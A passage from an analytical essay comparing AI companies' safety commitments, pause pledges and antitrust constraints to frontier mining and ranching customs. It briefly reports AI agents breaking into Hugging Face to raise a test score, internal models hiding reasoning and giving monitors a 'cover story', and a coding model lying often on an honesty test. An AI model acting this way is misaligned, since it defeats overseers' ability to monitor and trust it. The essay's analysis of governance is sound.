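Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes its approach of publishing model weights, which lets the businesses that use its models add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Its complaint about the index is fair for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models. But the complaint doesn't explain why Mistral had no full framework, since a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing the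 weights.

The finding about pause commitments depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

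Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out what the company would do if a model needed a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, that it did not yet have. The company could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft. Meanwhile, it would keep testing any new model still in training. If that model became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3, Anthropic promised to "pause training" until the company's security met the standard.

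A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, the company would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic replaced this system on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separated its own plans from the measures it thought the whole industry should take, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

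Anthropic still promised to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Such a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would delay the model until it could make a strong case that the model was safe or no longer had that lead. If there was strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had good safeguards, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good.

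Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor. A company would lose the most by pausing in that situation, and Anthropic wrote that such a race looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. An outside reviewer would have to assess the report if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important details from the public version. The company would also publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them, though it did not regard the goals as "hard commitments".

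Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

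Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that no one could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

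Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others kept going, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said that under the old rules there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because finding one could force a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

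The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the old commitment. Gallagher points out that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Yet Gallagher, much like Anthropic, thinks the policy failed because it applied to only one company. Anthropic concluded that it should promise less by itself, while Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the rules others judge them by.

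Anthropic reasonably argues that pausing while competitors continued might not have made the world safer. But the footnote shows that it had already considered careless competitors in 2025, and it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic did not break that commitment, because it changed the text before it had to pause, but anyone relying on the promise lost it at about the time it was becoming likely to matter.

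The new text made a practical difference within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus, amended on November 10, in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

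Version 2.2 had a similar threshold. Any model that reached it would have needed, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its weights. Under version 3.0, Anthropic planned ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and an outside review of its Risk Report, but it no longer had to stop if its security fell short.

Not every later change loosened the policy. In April, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fourth revision in less than five months. Anthropic publishes each version, so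 outsiders can follow the changes, but they have to keep rereading the policy to know what it currently promises.

### Two disputed releases

A company can also keep its policy unchanged but dispute what it means. Gallagher describes several such cases documented by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's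 standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI admitted it had no reliable way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before the release.

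The dispute over xAI, which makes the Grok models, concerned a limit on how often its models could lie. The company published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline for meeting the Seoul commitments. It promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test.

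xAI says the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks than in one that only talks. Unless the framework made an exception for coding models, xAI's defense is weaker than OpenAI's, because nobody disputed the score or the limit. The exact threshold made it easy for outsiders to notice the problem, but it did not stop the release.

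### Promises that companies kept

The clearest example of an if-then promise that worked is Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company was not certain its models had passed the thresholds, but it acted as though they had. It also reported that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this episode doesn't show what it would have done if they had been very expensive.

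Anthropic has also disclosed some of its own failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out everything a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. One of its remedies was to require the tests every six months instead of every three. It thought this would prevent rushed work, but the change also made the deadline easier to meet.

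Anthropic has carried out several of the duties it took on in 2026. It published one Risk Report with its new policy in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one safety goal in October, almost three months early. To meet it, the company built an automated system to look for ways around its protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with what outsiders had found in its bug bounties.

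In the fall of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. Evaluators with that access could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust.

More companies are also letting the government examine their models. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could credit only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing private information with the US government. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Google and Microsoft had promised almost three years earlier to work toward sharing such information.

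Stopping work is a harder test, because a company loses time while its competitors continue. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had given up its broader promise to pause. A company may therefore hold back a model even when its policy allows its release. But the pause covers release, not training, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that a general halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

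## Do AI companies have what made customary rules hold?

Frontier rules held best where people could see when someone broke a rule, had little to gain from breaking one and needed their neighbors' help, and where newcomers accepted the rules. AI companies have some advantages that miners and ranchers lacked, but they fall short on most of these conditions. For example, a miner could walk past his neighbor's claim and see whether anyone was working it. When Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models in November 2026, its rivals could see that no new model went on sale, but not what the company was still training.

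### What rivals and outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, but training and internal use are much harder to see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of November 24, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees doubted the companies could ever release them safely.

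People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would prevent most outsiders from testing the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's internal models when the company publicizes a result or when something goes wrong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. During a security test earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their test score. Hugging Face could complain about the break-in, but there might be no victim to complain if a company quietly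 skipped a safety test.

A miner who jumped a claim knew he had done it, but an AI company may not know that it has broken a promise. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a "cover story", so a company could sincerely report that its model was safe and be wrong.

Outsiders can see more of what AI companies do than they could in 2023. Evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and several companies let a government center test their models before release. Employees also talk to reporters, as Mills's article shows. But the article's anonymous sources described a general worry rather than a specific broken promise that a rival could check.

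### What a company could gain by breaking a promise

An AI company that kept training while its rivals paused could gain much more than the few square yards of gravel a miner got by jumping his neighbor's claim. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If one company kept up that pace in secret during a year-long pause, its models would end the year handling tasks about eight times as long as its rivals' models could.

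Longer tasks are worth more to customers, and the companies have investors to satisfy. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by late November 2026. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

The prize could also be permanent. Anthropic has written about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, though the company says AI has not reached that point. A developer that expected to get there first might hope for a lead its rivals could never close, and would then have little reason to fear what they might do later. Members of a claims club needed one another most at the auction, on the last day, whereas the largest reward in a race to self-improving AI might go to whoever stopped cooperating first.

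Fear of a disaster could make the prize less tempting, since a disaster would also hurt the people who run AI companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

Yet fear can also keep a race going. All the developers might be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Felstead cites this explanation from Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her coauthors. Felstead adds that a developer may think itself more careful than its rivals and conclude that it ought to stay ahead of them. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no company paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow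 if it did.

### What the companies need from one another

A rancher could hardly round up his cattle without his neighbors' help, but an AI company can train and sell a model without help from its rivals. The industry's closest equivalent to a ranchers' association is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers launched in July 2023.

The Forum's members have agreed to warn one another about dangers. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, the group announced that all of them had signed. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects:

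- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dangerous questions about biology and hacking. Sharing jailbreaks is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But the update gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much members share.

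Members can also withhold information, because all the sharing is voluntary. Sharing with the government is voluntary too, and Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) says it may be informal and depend on what both sides consider useful. The agreement's three subjects concern dangers, not whether members are keeping their safety promises. If the Forum expelled a member for breaking a safety promise, that company would lose some useful warnings but could still sell its models.

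The companies also cooperate to protect their property. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes a joint effort against adversarial distillation, which means training a smaller model, without permission, on a stronger model's answers. It estimates that the copy may reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with far less computing power. Wyoming's ranchers similarly pooled their money to hire detectives against cattle thieves. Such cooperation comes easily because each member is protecting something it owns.

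Suppliers of chips and computing power could threaten a company much more seriously. No developer can train an advanced model without chips, so a supplier could stop a company that broke its promises by refusing to sell to it, and do so more completely than exclusion from the roundup ever stopped a rancher. But the supplier would lose a very large customer. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power but also build their own models, so they would sometimes be cutting off a competitor, which a court might find suspicious.

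Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, has shown little interest in this role. Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the White House drafted an order to create a joint public and private AI regulator. The plan stalled after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed it.

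### Why antitrust law limits joint penalties

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could check on the others. An agreement to do so might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without weighing them, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

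Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause scheme. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models. The companies all investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet a stated safety threshold. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme.

| Version | What would make a company pause | Antitrust risk |
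|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed to nothing |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor tests the models and orders the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits what the others can sell |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | A binding promise, which they could back with checks and penalties | High, because a court might condemn it without considering safety |

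The legally safest kind of pause is also the easiest for companies to ignore. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would all help a pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But the companies might spend years in court before the question was settled.

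On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which sells Grok. The subscribers say the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown and wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies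 knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the companies invented the safety concerns.

Land officers at Burlington let a claims club ignore the federal ban on collusion at land sales. AI companies can't rely on such tolerance, because customers and state attorneys general can sue them even if federal officials don't.

Some lawyers think the companies have more freedom than they think they do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already lets companies work together on safety in several ways. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, but many wanted government guidance. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department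 for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan.

One of these experts noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) more bluntly call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a claims club that kept strangers from bidding on a family's farm could also keep strangers off land its members had never plowed.

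Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower proposal in July, a bill to let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. The bill would protect the kind of sharing the Frontier Model Forum already does, but probably not a joint pause or a penalty for breaking one.

### Would newcomers accept the rules?

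The strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American models. If the American companies paused alone for that long, the Chinese companies could catch up. Anthropic has warned that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. In its view, a useful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped.

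For such a rule to hold, Chinese and open-weight developers would have to gain something from it. Late arrivals in California could vote at the miners' meeting and take over idle claims, but a company six months behind would probably see a pause as a way to keep it behind. By mid-2026, the Chinese company Zhipu had still not published its promised safety framework.

A new American body may have a similar problem. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create a standards organization without government oversight. They hoped to start it by early 2027 and tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with its rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards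 body* (2026).

The organization would set standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying auditors. Li reports that its first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became powerful enough. Some people in the industry fear that open-weight developers will have little say in writing those standards.

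So far, the plan resembles Wyoming, where established ranchers made rules that later arrivals had to live under, more than it resembles a mining camp. But the founders have not settled who may join, so they could still give newcomers a vote. The Frontier Model Forum has also become more open and plans to try sharing information with developers that are not members.

### Who can change a promise?

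A member of the Johnson County club had to win a vote to change the club's rules, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework alone, as Anthropic did.

Being able to change a rule is useful when the facts are changing. Miners often amended their codes, and Anthropic had good reason to reconsider tests that gave unclear results. But the miners voted on changes together, whereas people who relied on a company's old policy have no vote when the company rewrites it.

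A shared standard could make companies' promises harder to change. According to Li, one job of the planned authority would be to spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. A company that wanted weaker rules would then have to persuade its rivals to accept them or openly refuse to follow the standard.

However, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan does not yet specify how the organization would enforce its standards. The companies modeled the organization on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has power over those firms partly because federal law requires most of them to join and a federal agency oversees it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but could not get it.

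### Promises that protect other people

Even if AI companies met every condition, they would have less reason than miners to keep their rules, because their safety promises mostly protect people who can give them nothing in return.

Suppose that waiting six months to release a model would cost a company $10 billion, and that releasing it now carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing the world $5 trillion. The average harm from an early release is $50 billion, so waiting is worth it for the world. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its average loss from an early release is only $5 billion, so it makes more money by releasing the model now.

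In this respect a safety promise is closer to a promise by hydraulic miners not to bury farms downstream, which their codes never contained.

Some AI harms would also be impossible to undo. A miner could ask a camp jury to return a jumped claim, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, and a later penalty can't help people who have already died in a disaster. Gold camps could tolerate occasional violations because one theft left the other claims intact. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single broken commitment might lead to a disaster.

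Frontier customs developed largely through trial and error, and some people want AI rules to develop the same way. Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* argues that America should rely at least as much on private rules as on government ones for now, because nobody yet knows how to measure AI safety and private groups can correct their mistakes faster. It also calls for government oversight of these groups. A reader replied that the essay lumps together very different kinds of regulation, including rules meant to prevent deaths. The argument about correcting mistakes is convincing when the mistake is a badly written reporting form, which a company can quickly fix, but much less so when it leads to an irreversible disaster.

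Other research on shared resources in AI concerns a problem closer to property. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, apply Elinor Ostrom's principles to the books, articles and other work that companies use to train language models. Authors have less reason to produce more of this work if companies take it without paying. Makridis and Ammons propose recording ownership with non-fungible tokens, which are unique entries in a shared digital ledger, and paying authors through automatic contracts. They suggest that users of AI systems help watch for violations and that penalties increase with the harm. They admit that enforcement is a major gap in how such tokens are used today.

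The proposal resembles a claims club's register, because authors would record what they own and would gain if others respected it. Safety promises have no similar owners, since a person who might die in an AI disaster has nothing to register and no share of the profits.

### Advantages the settlers did not have

California had thousands of miners, but only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Having few participants helps if a single defection would ruin an agreement. Suppose each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a pause for a year. The chance that all of them keep it is 59 percent with five companies and 12 percent with twenty. Real companies would watch one another, so one defection would make others more likely.

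A few large companies can also recognize one another and expect to keep dealing with each other for years. Duffy and Xie found more cooperation in large groups, but their players were anonymous. However, a small group has few members to join in punishing a cheat. In Johnson County, about sixty men could surround one cabin. If one of five AI companies breaks an agreement, the other four may decide they have to race to catch up.

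Governments could add outside pressure. Settlers often waited years for officials and courts, but AI companies work in countries whose governments could already pass a law or send inspectors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei urged the US government to require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. That September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI.

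Companies may keep a promise to avoid a stricter law, but only if they think the law might pass. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September. According to Li, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government would do more. The companies' customers were suing them at the time for negotiating with one another.

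Employees may be a better source of pressure. David Cleary thought men in the Brazilian goldfields did not seize claims partly because laborers would have refused to work for a thief. AI companies also depend on skilled people who could leave. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning its most advanced models, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). In July 2026 OpenAI researchers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. One of them, Leo Gao, compared a sudden surge in AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers must coordinate to slow down.

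It is hard to tell how much these objections have affected the companies' decisions. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Employees may have influenced these decisions, but the Hugging Face break-in may have too. Employees who hold shares in their company also have a reason to stay and hope that it wins the race.

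A company's reputation could matter too, since a business that uses AI for sensitive work has good reason to avoid a supplier known for breaking its safety promises. But customers can punish only the breaches they find out about, and some want faster progress. The subscribers who sued in September were objecting to a slowdown, so a company could also lose customers by keeping a promise.

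## Can AI promises become law, as the miners' codes did?

In 1851 California told its courts to apply the miners' own customs in disputes over mining claims. In September 2025 it did something similar for AI safety frameworks, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, as several already did voluntarily, and to follow it.

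### What the new laws require

The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies that take in more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using over 100 trillion trillion calculations. Besides its framework, such a company must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar.

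The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet those duties. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the act.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, including the commitments that companies made in Seoul. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce its models' risks. The rules differ more in how officials enforce them.

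| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on severity | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the company must say whether it had one | Same as California | Not mandatory under the act |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
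| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

If delaying a model would cost a company $10 billion, California's highest fine for one violation, $1 million, is a ten-thousandth of that cost. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in worldwide sales is $1.5 billion, which its executives could not ignore.

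The European rules also cover more kinds of harm. The American laws deal with catastrophes, which they define by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU adds dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

But a large fine is a weak deterrent if companies can doubt that the rule applies to them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the scope of the act's reporting duty depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told European officials about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

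### Why the modest bills passed

California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who later led the effort to pass SB 53. SB 1047 placed duties on suppliers of computing power and auditors as well as developers, and it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The industry fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown rule.

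Mandatory audits met similar resistance. The first version of the RAISE Act required them, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

This finding rests on a handful of bills. The successful ones cost companies little and also copied what they already did, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Legislators may have copied existing practice because they saw that it worked, or because they expected anything else to be defeated. Illinois's recently approved SB 315 is an exception because it requires outside audits.

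Anthropic also contributed to the process by publishing a proposal in 2025 to guide legislators. It would have applied only to the largest developers. CSIS was surprised that the proposal had no security measures, such as protection for model weights, because the weights are such an important asset. The other eight schemes all had security measures, so legislators evidently did not just adopt Anthropic's draft.

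Congress could accept the miners' rules easily because few other voters wanted the same land. A duty to publish a framework is similarly easy to accept because it places little burden on anyone. A duty to pause would be a much heavier burden on a company, and SB 53 lets each developer decide whether its framework includes a commitment to pause.

### A duty that a company can rewrite

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework now breaks California law. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI released a coding model that gave dishonest answers on a test more often than the company's framework allowed, and critics could only complain. If a company did this today, the attorney general could sue. A judge could also settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the month after the law took effect. The judge would decide whether OpenAI's framework was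 as ambiguous as the company said.

However, SB 53 holds a company to the promises in its framework only until the company changes them, which it can do at any time. If the change is important, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its broad pause commitment would meet this requirement, because the company published both the new policy and a long explanation.

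The fines could even discourage clear promises. xAI's limit was an exact percentage, which would make a violation easy to prove. A lawyer protecting the company might advise it to promise "appropriate" honesty instead. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how well a company follows its framework, but a vague promise is hard to break, so a company could easily say truthfully that it had kept one.

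Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, whereas the 1885 law against fences on public land required the district attorney to act if a citizen gave a sworn statement.

The state laws may not last. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped the idea. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would override them. CSIS argues that a federal law should build on what the states have learned.

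### Proposals for limits on everyone

State laws hold each company to its own framework, so a careful company can still fall behind a careless one. Late in 2026, leaders of the largest developers proposed limits that would apply to all of those developers.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. In his November essay, he went further and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the overall pace of development.

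VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that under this plan a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could also block training or releases. If each generation helped to build the next, that wait would allow at most four to six generations a year, even if building them took no time.

The wait is simple to describe but hard for outsiders to check, because a company can start using a model internally without telling anyone. The wait would probably work only if the evaluators inside the company could see which models its engineers were using.

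Amodei also believes that good practices can spread without a law. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He says that after a few do so, rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the pattern he describes resembles the way new mining camps copied the codes of older ones. He now thinks, though, that only a law can make every company comply.

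OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on November 30. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

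They suggest perplexity as a common yardstick. It measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. A score of 8 is like choosing between eight equally likely next words. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. It reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

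Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures and released Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks to using pretraining loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes these drawbacks in detail.

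First, loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

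Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looked worse without the model being any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give a model goals that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train models.

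Independent critics reached a similar view two days before Kaplan. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good but other ways of slowing development would be better. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with the limit. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a rule that lets each company write its own argument that a model is safe.

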